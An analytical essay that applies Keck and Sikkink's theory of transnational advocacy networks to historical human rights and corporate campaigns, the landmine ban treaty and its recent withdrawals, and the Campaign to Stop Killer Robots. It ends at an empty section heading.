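# Keck and Sikkink's theory of transnational advocacy networks applied to AI campaigns

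## How advocacy networks gain influence, according to Keck and Sikkink

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink define a transnational advocacy network as people and organisations who work across borders on an issue and who share values, a common discourse and a dense exchange of information. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) is their study of how people with little money and no formal role in negotiations change what governments and companies do. Much later research on international campaigning builds on the book, including work on the 1997 treaty against landmines. Of two newer campaigns on artificial intelligence, one seeks rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and another seeks to slow, regulate or prohibit the development of advanced AI because of severe risks. Both depend on decisions that only states and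 companies can make, as did the campaigns that Keck and Sikkink set out to explain.

Almost no theory of advocacy networks existed when Keck and Sikkink started, so they reconstructed the histories of particular campaigns and looked for recurring patterns instead of testing hypotheses. Sociologists call this approach grounded theory. Their main cases are human rights in Latin America, the protection of tropical forests, and violence against women, and a historical chapter covers the campaigns against slavery in the United States and footbinding in China. The method suits a new field, but the cases that suggested a pattern cannot also confirm it, so the book's claims about when networks succeed are best read as proposals to test on new cases.

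### Who belongs to a network

Keck and Sikkink list seven kinds of potential member: domestic and international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that do research and advocacy; local social movements; foundations; the media; churches, trade unions, consumer organisations and intellectuals; parts of regional and international intergovernmental organisations; and parts of the executive or legislature of governments. A network doesn't need all seven, but NGOs are central to every network and usually act first. A sympathetic official in a foreign ministry or a UN agency can therefore be a member of the network, not just someone it lobbies.

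Shared beliefs about right and wrong hold advocacy networks together. Keck and Sikkink contrast these networks with companies and banks, which cross borders for material gain, and with expert networks, whose members share beliefs about cause and effect, such as what a chemical does to the ozone layer. In practice, the line between advocacy and expert networks blurs. In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books in the field, Price (2003) discusses Matthew Evangelista's history of the scientists who worked across the cold war divide for arms control. They were recognized experts pursuing an activist goal, and the Soviet scientists were also state employees.

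### The boomerang pattern

The best-known part of Keck and Sikkink's theory is the boomerang pattern. It begins when people have a grievance against their own government, which ignores them, silences them or leaves them no court or parliament that would hear the case. They pass what they know to allies abroad, who take it to their own governments or to an international organisation, and these press the first government from outside. The local group gains access, leverage and often money. The foreign group gains evidence it could not collect itself, and it can credibly claim to struggle alongside the people concerned and not only on their behalf. Keck and Sikkink add that such partnerships produce considerable tension.

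Soviet dissidents used the pattern in the 1970s. In 1975 the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Helsinki Accords, which affirmed Europe's postwar borders, as Moscow wanted, and also included promises on human rights. The next year the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record where the government broke those promises. Orlov, whom the book quotes, reasoned that an appeal to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, would probably get no further than a regional office of the secret police, so Soviet citizens could reach their own government only through foreign governments. The group sent its reports abroad, American activists formed a counterpart called Helsinki Watch, and Western diplomats raised the abuses at the accords' follow-up conferences. Keck and Sikkink credit the accords with reviving the Soviet human rights movement and helping to protect activists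 from repression. The protection was limited, as Orlov was sent to a labour camp and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982.

Keck and Sikkink write that boomerang strategies are most common in campaigns against a state's domestic policies or behaviour. Strategies are more diffuse when a campaign seeks broad procedural change involving dispersed actors. People who want a new international treaty may have no single government to embarrass, and their own governments may be willing to listen. The absence of a boomerang in such a campaign is therefore not evidence against the theory, though it does mean that the theory's most distinctive mechanism explains less of what happened.

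### Four kinds of politics

Sending a grievance abroad achieves little unless someone there acts on it. Keck and Sikkink group the methods networks use to prompt such action into four kinds of politics.

Information politics means producing credible, usable information quickly and moving it to where it will have the most effect. Testimony counts as much as statistics, and activists use both to frame an issue by describing what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. Symbolic politics means using symbols, actions or stories to make sense of a situation for a distant audience. Leverage politics means calling on powerful actors to press a target that the network cannot influence on its own. The pressure may be material, through aid, trade or votes, or moral, when the network exposes the target to the disapproval of others whose opinion the target values. Accountability politics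 means holding powerful actors to policies or principles they have already stated, as the Helsinki monitors did.

The campaign over Argentina's disappeared, between 1976 and 1983, used all four tactics. After a military junta took power in March 1976, its security forces abducted suspected opponents, tortured them in secret detention centres, killed them and denied all knowledge of them. Amnesty International, the London-based human rights organisation, sent a mission that November and published its findings the following year. It estimated that the regime had abducted between 2,000 and 10,000 people, and it presented the abductions as a policy rather than as scattered crimes. Price, drawing on Ann Marie Clark's history of Amnesty, notes that "disappearances" had no name until the organisation treated them as a distinct category of abuse.

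The symbolic politics came from the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who from 1977 walked in circles in the central square of Buenos Aires in white headscarves, asking where their children were. People abroad could understand that even if they could not follow Argentine politics. Leverage came largely from Washington. The US Congress ended military aid in 1978, and the Carter administration held back export credit until the junta agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The commission spent two weeks in the country in September 1979 and published a damning report. Both the commission and activists in Washington used accountability politics. The commission judged Argentina by a declaration of rights that Argentina had joined in adopting in 1948, and the activists could point to a US law that already restricted security aid to governments with a consistent record of gross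 abuses.

Disappearances in Argentina fell sharply after 1978, and Keck and Sikkink attribute much of the decline to foreign pressure. But by then the armed forces had killed, jailed or driven out most of the people they regarded as enemies, which could also explain it. Keck and Sikkink compare Argentina with Mexico. When troops fired on student demonstrators in Mexico City in 1968, no human rights network existed to take up the matter, and the government faced almost no outside pressure. The comparison is good evidence that networks create pressure, but weaker evidence that pressure stops a regime from killing.

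### Companies as targets

The target actor, whose conduct a campaign wants to change, need not be a state. In the early 1970s, public health studies linked bottle feeding to infant malnutrition and death in poor countries, where many mothers had only dirty water to mix with formula. The British charity War on Want publicised the problem in a 1974 pamphlet about "the baby killer". A Swiss group translated it under a title that accused Nestlé, a leading formula seller, of killing babies. Nestlé sued for libel, which drew wide public attention to the accusation, and American activists launched a consumer boycott in 1977. The studies supplied information, the title provided a symbol, and shoppers gave the campaign material leverage that no government had to authorise.

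Later scholars adapted the boomerang model to campaigns against companies. McAteer and Pulver did so for oil companies in the Ecuadorian Amazon, and *Boomerang Politics* (den Hond and de Bakker, 2012) extended their model. One of its examples is a Honduran factory owned by the Canadian clothing maker Gildan. Workers who could not settle their complaints with local managers went to a Honduran monitoring group, and through it to the Maquila Solidarity Network in Canada. After Canadian television broadcast the allegations in January 2002, Amnesty, Oxfam and an investment fund that held Gildan shares joined the campaign. Gildan adopted one certification scheme after another, closed the factory, and finally opened a different one, promising the dismissed workers preference in hiring.

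Activists can also gain leverage through a company. IHC Caland, a Dutch supplier to the offshore oil industry, won a contract in Burmese waters in 1998. A Dutch coalition that wanted to isolate Burma's military regime pressed the firm at its shareholder meetings and through political parties and its banks. In 2003 the firm's new chief executive announced that it would accept no more Burmese contracts. Den Hond and de Bakker distinguish the primary target, which activists pressure directly, from the ultimate target, whose conduct they hope to change. Here the primary target, IHC Caland, made a concession, but the ultimate target, the military regime, was still in power.

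### Stages of influence and conditions for success

Keck and Sikkink assess a campaign's achievements using five stages of influence: getting an issue on the agenda, changing the stated positions of states and international organisations, changing institutional procedures, changing the target actor's policy, and changing behaviour. They call these stages because they think early successes make later ones more likely. For example, critics can hold a government to a principle it has publicly endorsed. They also warn against treating a change in policy as a change in behaviour. An official rule on logging in Sarawak, Malaysia, may not reflect what timber companies do there if nobody enforces it.

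The infant-formula campaign reached every stage, though Keck and Sikkink do not trace it through them one by one. The lawsuit and the boycott put the issue on the agenda. In 1981 the World Health Assembly voted 118 to one, with the United States opposed, to adopt an international code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes. Nestlé changed its procedures in 1982 by setting up an outside commission to audit its compliance. In 1984 it agreed to apply the code, and activists then suspended the boycott.

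The boycott changed the company's behaviour only in part. It ended direct advertising to mothers, because activists could show that the company influenced how mothers fed their babies. It did not end donations of formula to hospitals, the company's most successful marketing method. Keck and Sikkink explain that the public believed doctors and hospitals protected patients from corporate influence, so the longer argument that the company was responsible did not persuade people. Activists resumed the boycott over those donations in 1988.

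At the end of their book's first chapter, Keck and Sikkink report that networks have organised most effectively around bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, especially where there is "a short and clear causal chain (or story) assigning responsibility". A torturer's responsibility for torture, for example, is obvious. Activists also managed to blame the World Bank for the effects of projects it funded directly. They had much more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger and food riots, because the causal chain was longer and the fund negotiated with governments in secret. Keck and Sikkink also name legal equality of opportunity as a favourable kind of issue, citing slavery, women's suffrage and apartheid.

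Influence also depends on the network and its target. A network works best when it is dense, with many members, strong connections and reliable information flowing in both directions. It should include activists from the target country and people who can reach powerful institutions. The target must be open to pressure, either because outsiders control something it wants or because its practice falls short of its stated commitments. Countries that want to belong to a respected community of nations are the most susceptible.

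None of this is precise. People disagree about what counts as harm. When missionaries and British officials campaigned against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1920s, they met determined opposition from Kikuyu who defended the practice. Density is hard to measure, as Keck and Sikkink admit, and an analyst who knows that a campaign won will be tempted to call its network dense because it won. A fair application of the theory has to rest on facts about the issue, the network and the target that observers could have established before the outcome was known.

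### Tests, criticism and revision

Keck and Sikkink present information politics as a useful tool in the struggle for justice. The political scientist Clifford Bob instead described the competition for attention as a "Darwinian marketplace" in which urgent causes go unheard because they lack skilled advocates. Neither account rested on systematic evidence across countries and years, which Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) sought to provide in *Transnational Information Politics*. They counted 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty published on individual countries between 1986 and 2000. They then used regressions across 148 countries to estimate which country characteristics were associated with more of these publications, holding the severity of abuse constant. They also drew on 68 interviews with staff of Amnesty and Human Rights Watch.

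Amnesty issued about 25 per cent more background reports and 70 to 80 per cent more press releases on a country that was one point worse on a five-point scale of political terror. It also wrote more about countries it had covered the year before. Richer countries attracted more press releases, as did countries whose abuses the *Economist* and *Newsweek* were covering. A separate month-by-month analysis found that Amnesty and the media influenced each other. Recipients of US military aid attracted more background reports, though this result depended on the statistical technique. The United States was the subject of the most press releases, with 136. Of the ten countries with the deadliest armed conflicts, only Rwanda was also among those Amnesty reported on most.

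Amnesty staff mostly defended this pattern. They told Ron and colleagues that powerful states set examples that others follow, and that work on Western abuses protects Amnesty from the charge of bias. One manager said the organisation raised money by reporting on high-profile countries and spent part of it on less visible ones. Some staff were uneasy, and one said that Amnesty's work on Afghanistan had shrunk when the Western press left. The findings confirm the theory's claim that activists use information strategically, but they also show that a network's attention is a poor guide to where the harm is worst.

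One of the null results concerns the boomerang pattern. If international groups take up a country after local ones have mobilised, Amnesty should have written more about countries with more NGOs, but the regressions did not support this. However, the test was crude because it counted the NGOs registered with the Union of International Associations without identifying which of them had sought help abroad. Civil society also tends to be larger in freer countries, whereas Keck and Sikkink expect boomerangs where a government has closed the domestic channels. I think the finding leaves the pattern unconfirmed but does not refute it.

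Price raised a different objection, that by 2003 researchers had shown that activists matter and had catalogued what they do, but had explained much less well why some campaigns succeed and others fail. He saw some merit in the common complaint that scholars neglect failures. For instance, many activists believe that a weak treaty is worth having because they can build on it later. The case studies support this belief, but nobody had compared those cases with the weak norms that languished or died. Keck and Sikkink have a partial reply, since their book covers failures in Mexico in 1968 and Kenya in the 1920s, but a few failures they selected themselves cannot settle the question.

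Price also pointed out that many authors say a target yields because it cares about its reputation, but leave open how its leaders came to care. He drew attention to a condition in Susan Burgerman's work on human rights in civil wars, which is that a major power with overriding security or economic interests in the target state can prevent the enforcement of human rights principles. Price called the point sensible if unremarkable, but it is the first rival explanation to check whenever a campaign stalls, because even a well-organised network with a good cause may have been blocked by a great power's interests.

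Other scholars revised the boomerang in *Beyond the Boomerang* (2022), whose case is summarised in E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*. Much of their criticism is of Keck and Sikkink's followers, who reduced networks to NGOs and turned the route from local to international and back into a story of Northern organisations helping Southern victims. Recent campaigns often differ from that story. Vietnamese HIV/AIDS organisations reformed the policies of international donors by lobbying them from inside, and Mayan beekeepers joined local businesses to fight a multinational in the Mexican courts. These scholars propose the term "transcalar" for advocacy that crosses levels, from municipal to global, with or without a foreign partner. The concept covers more cases than the boomerang does, but its predictions are much more about the form campaigns will take than about whether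 they will win.

According to Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, 130 countries have restricted NGOs' access to foreign funding, and many governments use digital surveillance against activists. Both measures weaken the link between local groups and their foreign allies, often in the places where Keck and Sikkink would expect the boomerang pattern. Advocates have found other ways to exert influence. Private law firms do human rights work for free, some activists work directly with the independent experts who interpret UN human rights treaties, and online organisations mobilise their members against national politicians without seeking access to international bodies. Within networks, members still dispute who sets the agenda and whom to include.

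Hall and colleagues also point to a gap in the older research, which dealt mostly with liberal causes. Conservative networks now copy the same methods. CitizenGo, an online campaigning organisation with 18 million members, spent $32.7 million on campaigns against what it calls gender ideology in Europe between 2008 and 2018. Keck and Sikkink's definition covers such groups because it requires shared values without specifying which. Their conditions for success are harder to apply because they describe an issue, a network and a target, but make no separate allowance for an organised opponent.

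## The campaign to ban landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or disturbs it. For most of the twentieth century, armies regarded these mines as ordinary equipment, cheap to lay and useful for guarding borders, and international law restricted their use but did not ban them. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning them. The campaign for that treaty is a hard test of Keck and Sikkink's theory because governments rarely let outsiders decide which weapons their armies may hold.

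### From field hospitals to Ottawa

The early evidence came from people who worked with the wounded. In 1991 Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch, a part of Human Rights Watch, published *The Coward's War*, a report on Cambodia which estimated that one in every 236 people there had lost a limb. The same year two Red Cross surgeons, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, published a study in the *British Medical Journal* of 757 patients treated for mine injuries at two hospitals. Those who had stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg, and needed more blood and operating time than other mine patients.

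In October 1992 six groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a short history, lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. The groups wanted a ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring landmines.

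Governments already had a forum for such questions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. By custom its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The treaty's rules on mines did not cover civil wars, where much of the harm occurred. A review conference met in Vienna and Geneva between September 1995 and May 1996 to strengthen them. The members extended the rules to civil wars and prohibited mines that detectors cannot find, but they left most mines lawful and gave governments up to nine years to meet some of the new standards. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall widespread dismay at the result. Both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had called for a ban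 in 1994.

Canada then offered another route. In October 1996 it brought 50 states and 24 observers to Ottawa to plan the next steps towards a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return within fourteen months and sign a finished treaty.

### A different venue with different rules

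The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa process, differed from the CCW in who could vote and how many votes a decision required. Austria drafted a text for a total ban and held a meeting in Vienna in February 1997 to collect comments. The UN, the ICRC and the ICBL were also invited, according to *Adoption of the Convention*, an official history from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. In June, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels supporting a comprehensive ban. Only governments that endorsed it could participate fully in the final talks, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. Others could attend as non-voting observers. If the full participants could not agree, a two-thirds majority could decide. The delegates adopted their rules of procedure by consensus, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*.

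By custom, a single opponent of a ban could veto a strong text in the CCW. The Oslo conference began with a strong draft, and a government that wanted to weaken it needed the support of two-thirds of the participants. The United States, which joined the talks late, asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply, among other changes. African countries, including heavily mined ones such as Angola and Mozambique, made up about a third of the participants. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that they could block any concession to Washington if they voted together. Pro-ban states overwhelmingly rejected the last American demands, according to the Arms Control Association, and the conference adopted the treaty without the United States.

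The new rules produced a strong treaty by letting its opponents stay out of it. According to the Arms Control Association, the likely non-signatories included countries that had accounted for half or more of the world's past activity with these mines. The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval* reported that Russia, an observer in Oslo, stressed that the treaty "cannot be considered as universal". But without the new rules, there would probably have been no treaty for years. The Conference on Disarmament, the other UN forum available, also worked by consensus, and its members could not agree on what to negotiate first.

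The Ottawa treaty entered into force in March 1999. Its members may never use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They cannot attach reservations to the treaty.

### What the campaigners did

The main scholarly account is Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Price argued that activists changed what governments saw as their interests, in four ways. They spread information that led people to see mines as a humanitarian crisis, and they built networks that reached into governments. They grafted the ban on to rules that states already accepted, such as the duty to spare civilians and the taboo on chemical weapons. They also shifted the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain why they still needed mines. E-International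 Relations' *A Bloodless War* connects grafting with Keck and Sikkink's account of framing, since both involve fitting a new demand to values that institutions already hold.

The campaign's acts are easy to sort under Keck and Sikkink's four kinds of politics, although Price's list does not match them exactly. The surgeons' case counts were a strong example of information politics, because they came from doctors with no stake in arms control and described what a mine does to a body. Other numbers were weaker. Campaigners and UN agencies often said that more than 100 million mines lay in the ground, but in 1998 the US State Department cut its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million.

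Much of the campaign's symbolic politics relied on photographs of amputees, many of them children. In January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a minefield in Angola in a visor and protective vest, and pictures of her were published around the world. That August Handicap International put up the Broken Chair, a twelve-metre wooden chair with a splintered leg, opposite the UN's offices in Geneva. Diana died the day before the Oslo conference opened, which drew more attention to the cause. These symbols helped maintain pressure for a strong text, but they cannot explain why negotiations began, because Axworthy had issued his invitation before Diana went to Angola.

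The ICBL gained leverage from friendly governments. Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium and South Africa could draft texts, host conferences and lobby other governments, which the ICBL could not do alone. This leverage was mostly moral, as no one threatened to cut aid to or trade with governments that kept their mines.

Campaigners practised accountability politics by publishing lists of governments that had endorsed a ban and criticising those that stood in the way. Governments that had endorsed a ban then had a public commitment to live up to. The campaign's most effective single act of accountability politics came from a foreign minister, Axworthy, whose invitation made use of the same commitments. A first-hand account published by RFK Human Rights, an American advocacy organisation, describes ICBL members cheering while the governments sat silent. Even the sincere supporters were horrified,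 because they had come to plan a route to a treaty and now had to say whether they would sign one within about a year.

The boomerang pattern, in which people whose own government shuts them out seek pressure from abroad, fits this history poorly. All six founding groups were Western and could lobby their own governments freely. They had strong allies in Congress, and President Bill Clinton was an early champion of a treaty. The campaign wanted every army to give up the weapon, so no single government was the obstacle. The obstacle in 1996 was a decision rule, which the campaign's allies got around by leaving the forum. Keck and Sikkink expect more diffuse strategies when a campaign seeks broad change from many actors, so the case doesn't contradict them, but it does show that the choice of venue, which they don't list as a separate kind of politics, can matter as much as the four kinds they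 name.

Landmines suited the theory's conditions better. They cause bodily harm to innocent people, but the chain of responsibility is longer than in a case of torture, because the soldier who laid a mine may be unknown or dead when it explodes. Campaigners shortened the chain by blaming the weapon itself. They argued that no one could use mines without maiming farmers and children years later, so they did not need to identify who had laid a particular mine.

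### Middle powers, the cold war and military value

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* attributes the treaty to Canada's leadership and its cooperation with the ICBL. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, gave similar credit to small and middle powers in a speech quoted in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. This explanation is hard to separate from Keck and Sikkink's, because they count sympathetic officials as members of a network. But the groups launched their campaign four years before the Ottawa meeting, when hardly any government supported a ban, so the network does much to explain why governments were willing to listen to Axworthy. It does not explain his gamble, which alarmed even friendly diplomats, and the ICBL had no power to convene a treaty conference itself.

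The end of the cold war also helped make a ban possible in the 1990s. Canada and Norway could defy the United States on a weapons question at less risk to the alliance, and peace settlements in Cambodia and Mozambique brought in aid workers and peacekeepers who saw what mines did. But these changes do not explain why governments banned anti-personnel mines and left rifles legal, even though rifles killed many more people in the same wars.

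A third explanation is that states gave up a weapon they hardly needed. A 1996 ICRC study, endorsed by dozens of serving and retired officers, concluded that the harm mines did far outweighed their limited military value. Supporters of Price's account can reply that armies had thought mines useful for decades, so the campaign itself partly created the belief that they had little value. But the pattern of treaty membership favours the sceptics. The United States, which said it still needed mines in Korea, stayed out, as did Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all have large armies and tense borders. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012. The campaign was most persuasive among states that had little need for mines, so its success is limited evidence about weapons that armies consider essential.

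### How far the campaign got

Price published his article before the treaty took effect, so the scores that follow, which apply Keck and Sikkink's five stages of influence to later evidence, are not his findings. The campaign had put mines on the international agenda by the time the CCW review opened. Stated positions had also begun to change by then, even among states that never signed the treaty. The United States, for example, endorsed the eventual elimination of mines in 1994. Procedures changed when the Ottawa process replaced consensus negotiations and gave the ICBL a place at the talks. States changed their policy by joining the treaty, which had 166 members at its peak in 2025.

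Behaviour changed a great deal among members. According to Global Rift, which draws largely on the ICBL's annual *Landmine Monitor*, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 members have cleared every known minefield. The number of countries with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Some of these governments might have given up their mines anyway, so the conduct of non-members, whom the treaty does not bind, is a better test of the norm. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States used the banned mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. It also transferred none until 2024, when it agreed to supply Ukraine.

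Global Rift goes too far in saying that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. Russia laid them in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan mined their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. The United States has a better record, but some of its restraint may reflect a lack of need, because it fought few wars in those years that required it to hold a long front line.

Mines and other unexploded ordnance still killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, according to *Landmine Monitor* figures reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. On the fifth stage, the campaign therefore succeeded widely among treaty members but unevenly elsewhere.

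### Withdrawals near Russia

No state had left the treaty before 2025. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, citing the threat from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the Baltic states, on 10 January 2026 for Finland and on 20 February 2026 for Poland. A few states, including Lebanon, have joined, and the treaty still binds 162 states.

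The departing governments presented themselves as supporters of the treaty's aims. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs affirmed the country's commitment to the treaty's humanitarian objectives in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Poland, in the notice circulated by the United Nations (2025), promised to minimise harm to civilians and said that its values had not changed. On their own, these statements are weak evidence that the norm still influences states that leave, because the treaty's withdrawal clause, quoted by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, requires a state to explain its reasons fully.

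The five states that left the Ottawa Convention have begun preparing to use mines but so far have not laid any in a conflict. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Poland could mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026), and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines. None of the five is among the countries where *Landmine Monitor* found new use in 2026.

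Keck and Sikkink think that success at one stage makes the next more likely, but these exits show that a state can retreat from the fourth stage after many years. The exits also strengthen the argument about military value, since the danger of invasion had risen most for the governments that left. Norway complicates that argument because it borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. It hosted the Oslo conference, and its part in creating the ban may have made leaving harder, though its border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's.

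Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension, and Landmine Monitor (2025) called the move unlawful. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones.

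The treaty's members expressed "regret" at the five exits in the report of their December 2025 meeting, wording that New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama considered too weak. On 2 December, during the meeting, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would lift geographic limits on American use of mines. Abramson notes that this essentially reversed the Biden administration's approach. It also removes a restriction that had made the United States the best example of the treaty's influence on a non-member.

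## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of NGOs that wants a treaty to keep humans in control of decisions to use force. It began in 2013, and by May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Several of its leaders had helped win the landmine treaty, but this time they were trying to stop a weapon before it had any known victims.

### How the issue reached the agenda

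In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. For several years the committee reached mainly other experts, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020). Sauer is a member of the committee. Politicians began to take notice only after Human Rights Watch adopted the issue in 2012. That November it published *Losing Humanity*, a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that called for a preemptive ban. In April 2013 it and other groups launched the campaign in London.

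Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, raised autonomous weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council that summer, and CCW members began discussing them in 2014. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments agree almost unanimously that civil society put the subject on the UN's arms control agenda.

The weapons and the arguments against them changed little between 2009 and 2012, which suggests that the new sponsor made the difference. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied such sponsors, which she calls gatekeepers. These are established organisations whose choice of issues largely determines which issues other groups take up. On weapons, the main gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. In work published in 2011, Carpenter found that international rule-making followed when they took up small arms, but not on depleted uranium ammunition, which they neglected.

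In *Lost Causes* (2014), Carpenter used surveys and focus groups with practitioners to study how gatekeepers choose issues. She concluded that they judge a proposal partly on its merits and partly on its connections to people, organisations and issues they already know. Autonomous weapons fitted easily into a series of campaigns against inhumane weapons. Activists against the circumcision of infant boys, another of her cases, had no comparable ties to the major human rights organisations and did not win them over. One difficulty with this explanation is that gatekeepers prefer issues that are likely to succeed, so the issues they adopt may have had better prospects from the start.

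People and plans moved from the older campaigns to the new one through the same connections. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, helped found it. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who became its coordinator, had worked on landmines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer credit such veterans with building the strategy and getting NGOs into UN meetings. The campaign also took its main argument, that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and its main demand, a treaty banning the weapon, from the earlier campaigns. Like the landmine campaigners, its members started in the CCW and talked of leaving when progress stalled.

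### Letters, a film and a name

Rosert and Sauer draw on Keck and Sikkink's ideas about framing and social pressure but do not sort the campaign's actions into the four kinds of politics, although most of the actions are easy to classify.

Campaigners practised information politics by giving diplomats reports, expert panels and answers to common questions, and Rosert and Sauer think that governments learned a great deal as a result. The campaign in turn took its definition of autonomy from official US doctrine. Campaigners lacked testimony and case counts, so they relied on expert forecasts. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that shares the campaign's goals but is not formally part of it, published an open letter calling for a ban. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed the letter, which described autonomous weapons as a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder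 and nuclear arms. The signatories could speak with authority about what was becoming possible, but not about how armies would use it.

Activists turned to fiction for symbols. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the institute released in 2017 with advice from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows swarms of tiny drones using face recognition to kill students and politicians. The film helped people picture something abstract, but the attack it depicts had never happened.

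Rosert and Sauer observe that the name "killer robots" attracts the media and the public, and that news stories routinely include a picture of the Terminator. But the name also makes the weapons seem futuristic, which helps opponents of a ban call the talks premature. Carpenter's 2016 article on the influence of science fiction draws on interviews with leading campaigners and her observation of campaign events. She writes that science fiction gave activists and diplomats shared images but also exposed activists to ridicule, so they used it warily. In a survey experiment published in 2018, she and Kevin Young found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people choose which films they watch, so this is weak evidence that the films caused the opposition.

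The campaign's leverage came from governments, the UN and religious leaders. In September 2026 six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and others sponsored a forum in New York. Ministers and UN officials there called for treaty negotiations to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and that Pope Leo XIV also urged quick action. All this leverage was moral, since the campaign controlled nothing that the United States or Russia needed.

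France and Germany gave campaigners an opportunity to use accountability politics. President Emmanuel Macron told an interviewer in 2018 that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons, and German coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013. But *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that in November 2026 France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Macron had condemned the weapons without promising any particular treaty, so France could accept a partly binding document without openly contradicting him. Germany retreated more plainly from its earlier position, but its government faced few consequences.

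### What landmines and lasers had in their favour

Rosert and Sauer compared autonomous weapons with landmines and with blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before armies had brought them into general use. The laser ban is the more encouraging precedent because CCW members agreed to it by consensus. Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue it in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts, and it relied on private persuasion instead of shaming governments. The United States at first opposed a ban but became one of its leading supporters. It also secured a narrow text that covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

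Most people can imagine going blind or losing a leg, but autonomous weapons cause no typical injury to imagine, because a missile causes the same wound whether a person or a program chose the target. When Rosert and Sauer wrote, there were also no photographs of victims and no casualty figures.

The harder problem, in their view, is that autonomy is a function, not a class of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any system, and operators may use it for only some tasks. A drone that selects its own targets can look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Landmine campaigners could call for the abolition of an object, but opponents of autonomous weapons must explain which ways of sharing decisions between people and machines are unacceptable. They also have a weaker legal argument, since many critics accept that some uses could be lawful, and better software might eventually distinguish civilians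 from soldiers as well as people do.

The campaign also had weak support from states. Sweden and France had led on lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, but no state had taken the lead on autonomous weapons, and only 30 supported a ban in 2020. Rosert and Sauer compared this support with a threshold from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who proposed in 1998 that a norm spreads fast once about a third of all states, including influential ones, support it. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, since just 25 states supported a declaration against cluster munitions at the 2006 CCW review conference, yet a treaty followed two years later under Norway's leadership.

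Michael Horowitz and Julia Macdonald also compared the campaign with its predecessors in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017). They found a similar network of activists, but no comparable record of civilian casualties and much more uncertainty about how useful the weapon would be. Both comparisons predicted trouble for the campaign before the outcome was known, so they are a fair test of Keck and Sikkink's conditions.

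### Advice to the campaigners

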